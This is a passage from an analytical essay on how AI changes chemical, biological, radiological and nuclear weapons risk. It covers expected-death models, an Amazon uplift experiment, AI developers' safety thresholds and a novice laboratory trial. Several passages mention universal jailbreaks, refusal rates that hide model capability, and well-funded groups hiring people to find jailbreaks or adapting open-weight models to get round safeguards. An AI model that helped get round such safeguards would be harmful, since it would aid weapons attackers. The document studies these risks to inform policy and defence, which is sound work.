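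In the non-state biological case, AI doubles the chance of having the knowledge and raises the chance of production by half, so expected deaths triple from 20 to 60 a year. Better knowledge alone would add 20 deaths a year and better production alone would add 10, but together they add 40. The extra 10 arise because more attackers reach the production stage and a larger share of them succeed.

Of all the cases in the table, AI increases knowledge most in the non-state nuclear case, from 0.3 to 0.6. This adds only 1.5 expected deaths a year because nearly every attempt still fails for lack of fissile material.

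The order depends on the chance of obtaining fissile material. If AI also raised that chance from 0.0001 to 0.005, expected deaths from non-state nuclear attacks would be 150 a year, compared with 60 for biological attacks. The two would be equal at 0.002. Terrorists have tried to obtain the material so rarely that nobody can measure whether the chance is nearer to 0.0001 or 0.002.

### Four rankings from the same numbers

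People who rank these risks may be comparing the total risk, the risk that AI adds, the ratio of the risk with AI to the risk without it, or the severity of a successful attack. In the example, most of these measures produce different orders.

| Attacker and weapon | Total with AI | Added by AI | Ratio | Deaths per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-state, biological | 60 (3rd) | 40 (2nd) | 3.0 (1st) | 10,000 (3rd) |
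| Non-state, nuclear | 3 (4th) | 1.5 (4th) | 2.0 (2nd) | 100,000 (1st) |
| State, biological | 72 (2nd) | 18 (3rd) | 1.3 (3rd) | 4,000 (4th) |
| State, nuclear | 630 (1st) | 90 (1st) | 1.2 (4th) | 50,000 (2nd) |

The total includes danger that existed long before AI, which is why state nuclear weapons dominate it. The ratio does not account for how large the risk was to begin with, so a threefold increase in a small risk outranks a modest increase in a huge one. Severity does not account for how likely the attack is.

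Each measure suits a different decision. A government deciding how much to spend on guarding fissile material should care about the total, while an AI company deciding whether to release a model should care most about what the model adds. Experiments usually report something closer to a ratio, such as the 4.7-fold increase CSIS described in the odds of a feasible protocol. A large ratio for novices may still mean few added deaths if novices almost always fail at a later stage.

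The claim that AI adds least to nuclear risk is about the "added by AI" column. In this example, it is true for non-state actors but false for states. Different numbers could reverse either result, but the example shows that the claim can be right for one tier and wrong for another.

Expected deaths also don't show how the harm would be spread over time. The 60 deaths a year from non-state biological attacks represent a 0.6 per cent annual chance of 10,000 deaths, and most years would have none. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise governments and companies to map likelihood against severity instead of relying on a single figure. They also warn that estimates for rare catastrophes tend to span a very broad range, and therefore recommend including a margin of safety in thresholds.

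### An estimate for lone attackers

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) did the calculation for one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people makes a virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He sorted potential attackers into about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others. For each type, he estimated how many could make a virus, how many would escape detection and how many would try in a given year. He then estimated the chance that a release would become an epidemic and the number of deaths.

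He compared the present with a future in which AI coaches people through laboratory work and helps them plan an attack. In that future, an extra 10 per cent of science graduates could make a complex virus. His central estimate of the annual chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.15 per cent to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

Science graduates account for most of the risk that AI adds in Righetti's model. Before allowing for detection, his figures imply that AI raises attempts by capable biology PhDs from about 0.009 to 0.018 a year, and attempts by capable science graduates from about 0.006 to 0.132. Each graduate remains less able and less willing than each PhD, but there are far more graduates. Righetti also assumed that AI would double the rate at which capable people without biology doctorates try, so his model includes an effect on intent as well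 as capability.

Righetti's 90 per cent range for the annual chance runs from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without the AI coach and from 0.15 to 13 per cent with it. The top of the first range is above the central estimate of the second. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) reviewed his analysis and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate rose from 0.1 per cent without the coach to 0.6 per cent with it. This is close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers may have anchored on his numbers.

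Anterola and colleagues set out a similar calculation for biological risk but concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical threshold. Chin avoids the problem by mapping the steps from model to harm as a flowchart without probabilities. The flowchart can show where to intervene but not which of two risks is larger. Righetti's method is more useful for a ranking because it exposes the assumptions that drive the result, but his ranges are too wide to separate risks of similar size.

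A ranking would also need an equivalent estimate for every weapon and every tier. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a general procedure for producing such estimates. Analysts first estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how a given level of AI performance would change each term in that estimate. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws thousands of possible values from the experts' ranges and calculates the risk for each, which gives a spread of possible risks instead of one number.

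*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports tentative results from nine models of cyberattacks. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of them, and no single factor, such as the number of attempts or the chance of success, accounted for most of the increase. AI did not consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse. The pattern may differ for weapons, because cyberattacks need few physical materials, but this result is a reason not to assume that uplift rises or falls steadily from one tier to the next.

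### Amazon's test of four weapon types

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports an experiment by researchers from Amazon and Nemesys Insights that, unusually, tested all four weapon types with one method. It measured how much an unreleased AI model improved non-experts' attack plans, so it addresses the middle term of the calculation but not the number of attempts.

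The definition of a non-expert varied by weapon. Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological exercises had taken at least one relevant college-level course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Participants in the nuclear exercise needed no coursework and could have taken at most two courses in nuclear science. The researchers reasoned that complete beginners could not act on technical guidance and that more skilled people could already plan an attack, so they excluded both groups.

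The case for leaving out skilled people is weak, because AI might supply some of the weapons skills that Ouagrham-Gormley's sub-experts lack.

In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, a lone attacker with $7,500 wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. In the nuclear scenario, a smuggler with $75,000 wanted to obtain enough fissile material for one weapon and move it across a border.

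For each weapon, one group planned without AI on the first day and revised its plans with AI on the second. Another group planned only without AI, and a third only with it. People without the model had the internet and an ordinary search engine. The researchers compared groups to measure help with a new plan, which they call "generative uplift". They compared the first group's two days to measure help with an existing plan, which they call "revisionist uplift". Nobody revised a plan without AI, so some of the improvement on the second day could come from four more hours of work.

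Sixty-seven specialists rated the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI. Technical experts scored accuracy, completeness and the chance of success at each stage. Experts on terrorism and organised crime scored the chance that the attacker could carry out the non-scientific tasks and avoid the police. The raters judged each stage as though the earlier ones had succeeded, as the calculation requires.

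The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if at least one score improved in both comparisons. The improvement had to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, after correcting for testing many scores at once, and equal to at least a tenth of the scale. An overall finding of uplift also required expert-level instruction in at least 10 per cent of cases, interactive technical instruction in more than 70 per cent, and an estimated success rate above that weapon's threshold, which came from historical records.

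| Weapon type | Material uplift | Rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery (bar) | Estimated chance of mass casualties (bar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%), for smuggled material | Not tested |

Only the radiological exercise met every criterion, and the researchers describe its result as "slightly above" the threshold. Amazon then gave the model further safety training and updated its content filters. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

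In the chemical exercise, raters found expert-level instruction in 69 per cent of cases, slightly more than in the radiological exercise, but the plans people made with AI were not materially better than those made with a search engine. The study could have missed smaller improvements, because it had about 45 people in each group and used a strict correction for multiple tests.

The last two columns are hard to compare because their historical bars differ. Of 387 recorded chemical plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, 214 led to its use, which sets the bar at 55 per cent. For radiological plots the figure was 3 of 42, or 7 per cent. With the bars swapped, the radiological plans would have failed and the chemical plans would have passed, so this part of the test partly reflects how often past terrorists succeeded. The finding of material radiological uplift does not depend on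 the bars.

The nuclear result covers only theft and smuggling, not building a weapon, and its attacker has ten times as much money as the other attackers. It is some evidence that the model gave non-experts little help with obtaining fissile material, the stage that matters most for them. It is not evidence about how much the model would help a government that already has reactors and weapons engineers. It also doesn't show that nuclear ranks lowest, because biological weapons showed no material uplift either, and the researchers considered them the least concerning of the four.

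### Bajema and Zarka's expert survey

Bajema and Zarka asked specialists for their judgement instead of testing a model, because there are very few historical cases of AI in weapons programmes. They reviewed the literature and interviewed experts, then used the results to write a survey of about 150 questions on every stage of the weapon pathway, operational planning and disinformation. Respondents rated their agreement with statements and could add comments. Workshop participants then discussed the findings and possible developments over the next five to ten years.

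The main conclusion was that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". Respondents broadly agreed that AI could speed up or support many stages of the work, but that the greatest risks would come from actors who already had expertise and resources. They expected the largest near-term effects in planning, operational support and disinformation. The report's later trend analysis complicates this conclusion by forecasting that AI will help mid-level actors most with biological and chemical weapons.

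An accelerator multiplies the chance an actor already has, which fits the formula. Doubling a chance of 0.3 adds 0.3, while doubling a chance of 0.0001 adds only 0.0001. But the conclusion is about how much each actor gains, and risk also depends on how many actors there are. Righetti estimates that most of the added risk comes from science graduates, although biology PhDs remain more capable. Both findings can be true if AI helps each expert more but there are far fewer experts. They also concern different technology, since Righetti imagined an AI coach much better than the tools Bajema and Zarka's respondents knew.

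The survey cannot supply numbers for the formula. Respondents' agreement that AI "can aid" a task does not show whether AI raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.11 or to 0.5. The published overview mostly summarises answers in phrases such as "most respondents agreed", so readers cannot tell how strong or how divided opinions were.

The samples were also small, with 17 to 53 people answering most core questions. Even a random sample of 20 would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points on a result of 60 per cent, and these samples were not random. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries, and the project deliberately favoured people who advise governments. Such people know the subject well, but they have probably read the same reports and attended the same meetings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who formed their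 views independently.

### What expert judgement can establish

Experts can find mistakes in a plan, identify the stage at which an attacker would probably fail, and explain why. Structured surveys can also show where experts disagree. In the Amazon experiment, technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties from AI-assisted biological plans at 2.6 per cent, while experts on terrorism and organised crime put it at 19.6 per cent for the same plans. The researchers used the lower figure, which was below their threshold of 4 per cent, although the higher one would have exceeded it.

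Disagreements of this size are common when experts estimate the chance of rare attacks. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached vastly different conclusions. He also cites a 2005 survey by US senator Richard Lugar, in which experts estimated a 50 per cent chance of a CBRN attack within five years. The outcome of that one period could not show whether 50 per cent was a better estimate than 20 per cent.

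Waiting for more evidence helps very slowly. The chance of ten years without a lone attacker causing an epidemic is about 98.5 per cent if Righetti's estimate of 0.15 per cent a year is right, and still about 90 per cent if his estimate with the AI coach is right. A decade without such an epidemic would therefore be little evidence for one estimate over the other, even though one risk is about seven times the other.

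Experts have better evidence about which stage would stop an attacker than about how likely the attacker is to get past it. They can draw on decades of state programmes, on failed plots and on cases such as Aum Shinrikyo, where Bleek could examine what went wrong. The judgement that most groups would fail to obtain fissile material therefore deserves much more confidence than any figure for how often one would succeed. The ranking in the worked example also depends on that figure, because it reverses if the chance of success at that stage is 0.005 instead of 0.0001.

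## Which actors do AI developers and governments plan for?

Most large AI companies now publish a frontier safety policy, which sets out the model capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. Zhang describes these policies as if-then commitments. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the company must respond, for example by limiting access to verified users or by not releasing the model. A weapons threshold usually describes whom the model could help, so it shows which actors the company plans for.

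AI developers plan mainly for people with some scientific training who work alone or in small teams and want a known chemical or biological weapon. Several also plan for experts or well-funded teams. The developers' weapons thresholds rarely mention governments, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons.

### The actors in six policies

Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the policies of twelve developers as of 21 April 2026. The table covers six of those developers. Anthropic has revised its policy three times since then, and its row reflects the July version. The other rows reflect the versions Zhang surveyed.

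| Developer | Policy version | Actors named for CBRN weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds; well-resourced teams |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Novices with basic relevant training; experts |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Meta | 2.0, April 2026 | A range from small cells of low or moderate skill to well-resourced groups of highly skilled people |
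| Microsoft | February 2025 | Medium-skilled people, such as those with a technical education; experts with PhD-level education |
| Amazon | February 2025 | People who are not experts in the subject |

These descriptions are hard to compare because they measure different things. A biologist with a doctorate and almost no money would count as an expert under Microsoft's policy and as a low-resourced actor under Google DeepMind's.

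Most companies also don't define their terms. Zhang points out that several promise realistic tests, but that a test can be realistic only for a particular attacker. For example, testers must decide whether to give a model five attempts at a task or a hundred. That should depend on how much time and money the attacker has, and a label such as "low-skilled" specifies neither. Meta goes furthest towards solving this problem by promising to consider an attacker's money and access to computing power, restricted materials and laboratories.

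None of the six companies mentions a state in the CBRN passages that Zhang collected. Google DeepMind mentions well-resourced state actors, but only in connection with cyberattacks. The companies may have judged that governments need little help from a commercial chatbot, but the passages do not show whether the companies examined state programmes at all.

Zhang found no descriptions of attackers in the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia. He also notes that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely not made this kind of disclosure. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Its developer cannot withdraw it or monitor its use, so the only chance to consider who might misuse it is before release.

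### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two levels for chemical and biological weapons. The lower level covers weaker actors with known weapons, and the higher level covers stronger actors with new ones.

| Level | Actor | Weapon | Capability threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Non-novel chemical or biological | The model significantly helps them make or obtain the weapon and use it | Filters on the model's use, access controls and security against theft |
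| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Novel chemical or biological | The model can replace scarce, world-leading specialists | Protections at least as strong, over more uses, plus advice to policymakers |
| OpenAI High | Novices with basic relevant training | Known chemical or biological | The model gives meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 | Strong safeguards before release and strong security |
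| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or a model working without human intervention | Novel; for a model working alone, also regulated biological threats | The model enables an expert to develop the threat, or completes the full technical cycle itself | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

CB-1 and CB-2 are short names for the two chemical and biological thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic's example of a CB-1 actor is someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage, which excludes small poisonings.

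At CB-1, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 safeguards. These include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers) and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. Trusted users can receive exemptions from the classifiers.

Anthropic's view of the attacker also determines which protections matter most. In May 2025, it said its main concern at this level was large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, than through theft of the model. It therefore decided that its ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model.

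CB-2 concerns a much stronger attacker. A model meets the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a novel weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The weapon must be capable of causing harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic suggests there may be hundreds of such specialists. Its example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top universities.

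Anthropic and OpenAI both use a fixed baseline. Anthropic estimates what the team could do if the best AI models were still those of 2023, and OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021.

Anthropic promises less at CB-2 than it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that developers show that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably jailbreak a model or cause a catastrophe with a stolen copy. It says this would probably require security close to RAND's fourth level, which corresponds to the OC4 operations of leading state-sponsored groups. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* likewise lists ASL-3 as the minimum Anthropic commits to at both thresholds.

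### How the stronger actor changed

Anthropic has redefined the actor at its higher threshold more than once. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop CBRN weapons. By the time of Zhang's survey in April 2026, Anthropic's example of the actor was a "moderately resourced expert-backed team", with no mention of a state. In May 2026, it adopted the current wording about replacing world-leading specialists.

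Anthropic said it made the May change to track the threat more closely. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic considers the change a clarification, not a substantive revision. It records a passage from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, the document Anthropic published about the model's abilities and safety tests.

Read literally, though, the new threshold is harder to reach. A model might save a team of experts months of work but be unable to replace a world-leading specialist. Such a model could have met a threshold based on assisting the team, but would not meet the current one.

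The difference matters because, according to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop WMD. The company warned that clearly ruling this out might soon be difficult or impossible. Zhang reports that the expert tests suggested the model multiplied researchers' efforts but could not produce truly novel insights.

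A model like that is an accelerator in Bajema and Zarka's sense. It was a borderline case under the old wording and would probably fall below the threshold under the new one. But the new wording helps evaluators because it names a specific bottleneck. They can compare a model's work with a leading specialist's more easily than they can decide how much help is "substantial".

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

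OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats. OpenAI associates this level with the danger that non-state actors could carry out chemical or biological terrorism more often.

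The definition does not specify how many novices must benefit. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch points out that it could mean 0.01 per cent of them or all of them. For the 20 million people with science or engineering degrees in Righetti's model, that would be 2,000 people or all 20 million.

A model is rated Critical if it can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat or, when connected to laboratory tools, complete the full cycle of making a regulated or novel biological threat by itself. Notebookcheck wrote that the High rating of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, means the model cannot yet create a novel virus or chemical threat entirely on its own. This explanation omits the first condition, under which a model that still needed an expert to direct it could also be Critical.

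OpenAI's most recent biological rating is for GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of Astra for biology and drug development that it released on 30 October 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI rated it High, not Critical, in biology and chemistry. The model has the same weights as Astra, and OpenAI changed only which requests it answers and who can use it.

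On a set of questions about biological risk, Astra refused 29.2 per cent and answered 63.3 per cent correctly, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent and answered 78.3 per cent correctly. Since the two models have identical weights, the difference in correct answers is probably due mostly to refusals rather than knowledge. Someone who tested only the public version of Astra and counted refusals as failures would underestimate what the model could do for an attacker who got around its safeguards.

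OpenAI corrects for this by also calculating a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85 per cent by this method, above the 80 per cent that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. With refusals counted this way, the model exceeded the High thresholds on three of four evaluations. OpenAI cautions that the tests cover specific abilities and do not fully measure whether a model could help cause biological harm.

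The High rating covers a wide range of ability. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, and a much more capable model has the same rating fifteen months later. A policymaker who follows only the ratings would see no change, even if the newer model were far more useful to trained scientists.

OpenAI's experience with cybersecurity suggests what might happen after a Critical rating in biology. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, and the company released it with stronger safeguards. A Critical rating therefore requires stronger safeguards but does not necessarily prevent a model's release.

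OpenAI's High and Critical levels may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. The company's October rating of GPT-Rosalind-6 still used both levels.

### Sorting users by institution

OpenAI cannot easily measure a user's skill or intentions, so it guards against attackers by checking the institution of anyone who wants access to GPT-Rosalind-6. An organisation must show that it has a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use for the model, and adequate governance and access controls. Government bodies have a separate route for approved biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence work.

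These checks should stop most lone novices, who have no such institution behind them. They are less suited to insiders such as Zhang's radicalised graduate researcher, who works in a laboratory at a university that could be a legitimate customer. OpenAI addresses part of this problem by requiring customers to restrict the model to authorised users and to have qualified people review its results before they inform experiments. These measures depend on the customer, so they would work better in a laboratory where colleagues check one another's work than in one where a trusted researcher works alone.

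The same problem arises with Anthropic's exemptions for trusted users. Loosening safeguards for legitimate scientists is reasonable, because medical research needs the knowledge those safeguards restrict. But it also gives the fewest restrictions to people with the training and equipment to use dangerous advice.

### Strong groups that want known weapons

The two-level design does not clearly cover one important case, a well-funded organisation that wants a known weapon. CB-1 and the High level cover people with basic training who want a known weapon, while CB-2 and the first condition for Critical cover stronger actors who want a novel one.

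Aum Shinrikyo was such an organisation. It was much more capable than the people described in CB-1, but its biological programme failed with known organisms, so Anthropic's test for novel weapons would not apply to it either. AI that solved the cult's practical problems could have been extremely dangerous even if it produced nothing new.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and European rules, shows how a developer can overlook this case. It divides CBRN capability into three tiers, and the upper two repeat the definitions of High and Critical. The lowest tier includes models that give minimal help beyond public information and models that give minor uplift or lower barriers "to experts". Under this wording, a model that made work on known weapons considerably easier for trained people could stay in the lowest tier if it did not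 help novices enough to reach the next one.

The safeguards that companies introduce for novices also offer some protection against large organisations, because they apply to everyone who uses the product. A model that can substantially help an expert will often help a novice too, and would then cross the lower threshold.

A safeguard that stops a novice may not stop a group with money and time. Anthropic's recommended standard for CB-1 refers to individual users and relatively small teams, and Anthropic recommends a higher standard only at CB-2. A wealthy group could hire people to look for jailbreaks or adapt an open-weight model instead. Meta's list of actors handles this case better because it includes a well-resourced group of highly skilled people without suggesting that they all want something new.

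### Nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of its tracked categories in 2025. Its earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* had a single tracked category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with levels from low to critical. The 2025 version still tracks biological and chemical capabilities, but it lists nuclear and radiological capabilities as a "research category", which has no High or Critical threshold.

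A tracked category must meet five criteria. OpenAI must be able to identify a plausible route from the AI model to the harm, and to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, impossible to achieve in the same way with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI says that research categories do not yet meet these criteria, but does not say which criteria nuclear and radiological capabilities fail. If it finds a nuclear or radiological capability, it may strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government.

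The *Frontier Governance Framework* gives more specific reasons. One is that nuclear weapons require fissile material, specialised equipment and other physical resources that are hard to obtain. Another is that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study the risk by itself.

The physical barriers suggest that the risk is low for most actors, but secrecy suggests only that OpenAI cannot measure it. If a model could help a state programme with a classified problem, OpenAI's staff might not recognise a correct answer. OpenAI's decision to move nuclear weapons into a research category is therefore weak evidence that AI adds little to nuclear risk.

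The reasons OpenAI gives apply almost entirely to nuclear weapons. Radiological weapons need neither fissile material nor a classified warhead design, and they were the only type to show material uplift in Amazon's experiment. Grouping the two types together may still make administrative sense.

Anthropic has similarly narrowed its thresholds, from CBRN weapons as a whole in 2025 to only chemical and biological weapons now. The policy gives no reason for the change. Nuclear work might still fall under a different threshold, for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development. That threshold is also where Anthropic explicitly considers users backed by top-tier states.

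To decide whether a model meets that threshold, though, Anthropic currently tests only whether it can automate AI research. It argues that this ability is easier to measure and that rapid AI progress could soon lead to the other dangers. A model that was unusually good at one kind of weapons work but could not automate AI research would not meet the test.

Zhang found that when most developers describe possible attackers, they concentrate on chemical and biological weapons and write less about who might use AI for nuclear or radiological ones. Google DeepMind, however, refers to AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a whole, and Amazon has tested its models for risks from all four types.

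### Who tests what in government

Secrecy also affects how governments divide the work. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear weapons. It has the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model's answer about them is dangerous, and it has helped develop nuclear safeguards for AI models.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, deals with commercial AI more broadly. The department set up CAISI in its present form in June 2025 and asked it to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The UK AI Security Institute also focuses on chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and it researches other risks from advanced AI.

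Under this arrangement, nuclear specialists handle nuclear questions, and bodies that specialise in AI handle most others. It is less obvious where radiological weapons belong, because they do not require the secrets that make NNSA indispensable for testing AI for nuclear risks, and they are not among the examples given for CAISI.

The European Union instead has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies can use to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The companies assess the risks themselves and document how they manage them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of its plan under the code.

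Regulation has brought nuclear and radiological weapons back into OpenAI's documents, at least formally. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists CBRN attacks and accidents as one of four risk categories. It also sets a much lower threshold for harm: a model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would meet that threshold but could fall short of the one in the *Preparedness Framework*, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries. However, the two upper CBRN tiers still mention only chemical and biological threats, so the legal category is broader than the thresholds OpenAI uses to judge its models.

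Zhang finds that governments have so far mostly required companies to be transparent about CBRN and cyber risks, without prescribing technical measures. British and American bodies have recognised that restricting the release of open-weight models is one of the strongest safeguards, but he finds no clear procedure for deciding when to use it. Companies therefore still choose most thresholds, although governments contribute knowledge and tests.

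### The criticism that the field fixes on lone attackers

In a February 2026 article in TIME, which RAND also carried, Hersman and Nelson argue that the field concentrates too heavily on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". They accept that AI has made it easier to engineer a pandemic, and they credit companies for responding. But they say this one scenario has crowded out others and left states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

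Hersman and Nelson also think companies test their models for too few kinds of weapons. They observe that some developers publish tests of whether a model could help cause a pandemic, but give no comparable detail about chemical weapons or improvised explosives. Tests involving viruses are a poor proxy for those risks. Chemical and explosive attacks could still kill many people, and Hersman and Nelson consider them more likely than an engineered pandemic.

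The policies support much of this criticism. OpenAI says it prioritises biological evaluations and uses them as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight evaluations under "Biological and Chemical", and every title that names a subject names a biological one. Amazon's experiment is an exception because it covered all four weapon types.

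The criticism is less accurate about actors. "Lone wolf" describes developers' concerns too narrowly, because Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all consider experts or well-resourced teams as well as novices. The criticism is right about states, which have almost disappeared from the weapons thresholds. Anthropic's March 2025 threshold for state programmes shows that a company can write a threshold that covers them.

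One argument for the present focus is that companies should put most effort where a mistake would do the most harm and where they can do the most to prevent it. OpenAI prioritises biology because biological attacks could be more severe than chemical ones. Novices also depend more on commercial products than states do. A refusal from ChatGPT may barely slow down a government, which can train its own model, adapt an open-weight one or use its own experts, but it could deprive a novice working alone of the only expert help available.

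Righetti's estimates support this reply, since most of the risk that AI added in his model came from the large number of science graduates. CNAS's view that states are unlikely to launch large-scale biological attacks in the near term also supports it. On this evidence, a company can reasonably spend more on stopping novices from making biological weapons than on any other single scenario.

The reply works less well for organised groups, which may use the same commercial products as individuals but with more people, money and patience. Bajema and Zarka's experts also expected the greatest risks to come from actors who already had expertise and resources. A company that tests its model only with novices would miss much of the help the model could give such a group.

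The reply also doesn't justify using biological tests to measure chemical risk. Even if chemical weapons deserve less attention, a company still needs some direct evidence about them. Hersman and Nelson add that a person who uses AI to explore a chemical or explosive attack today could be rehearsing for a biological one. Aum did pursue both chemical and biological weapons, but its biological releases came before its sarin attack in Tokyo. Companies should therefore watch for a change of weapon in either direction.

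Hersman and Nelson recommend that governments and companies cooperate more closely on threats from states. Governments have intelligence about hostile programmes, while companies understand their models and can see when users behave suspiciously. The proposed partnerships would bring together people with the security clearances to examine both kinds of information. Staff with access to classified information could help test whether a model's answers would be useful to a weapons programme, which would address the problem OpenAI gives as a reason for treating nuclear weapons separately. The public would probably see few of the results, so outsiders would still find it hard to judge how well developers and governments had planned for states.

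## Who gains most from AI in biological weapons?

Among people outside government, trained scientists with no weapons experience probably gain the most from AI, but the best public experiments have tested novices. AI helped them a great deal with written biology questions but much less in a laboratory. States may gain more than anyone, although the public evidence about them is mainly expert opinion and a few cases that one AI company chose to publish.

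In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found that research on AI and biological risk was at an early stage, often speculative, or weak in its methods and transparency. The paper examined two possible dangers: chatbots that supply information and plans, and specialised tools that help design new biological material. Two studies from February 2026 provide much better evidence about chatbots.

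### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial that CSIS cited. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and half had a background in biology, but few had much laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could use a fully equipped laboratory for five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

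Half the participants, chosen at random, had only the internet. The other half also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running. Participants worked alone and were given a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.

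The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

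Results for the individual tasks slightly favoured the AI group, which had the higher success rate on four of the five. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, and people with AI succeeded about six days sooner. That difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but that comparison is less reliable because it excludes the people who dropped out, who may have differed between the two groups.

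Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the model's estimate was only about 1.3, whereas a 1.4-fold gain at each of three tasks in a row would compound to nearly threefold. One likely reason is that a smaller share of people finished the DNA task with AI than without it.

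People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries over. Still, early obstacles such as choosing a method stop many beginners, and a person who gets past them may eventually finish.

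The trial gave everyone a laboratory, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Even with these advantages, about 94 per cent of participants failed to complete the core tasks. The trial also did not cover large-scale production, weaponisation or delivery. However, a determined attacker could work for longer than the trial's eight weeks, and five participants completed the core tasks without AI.

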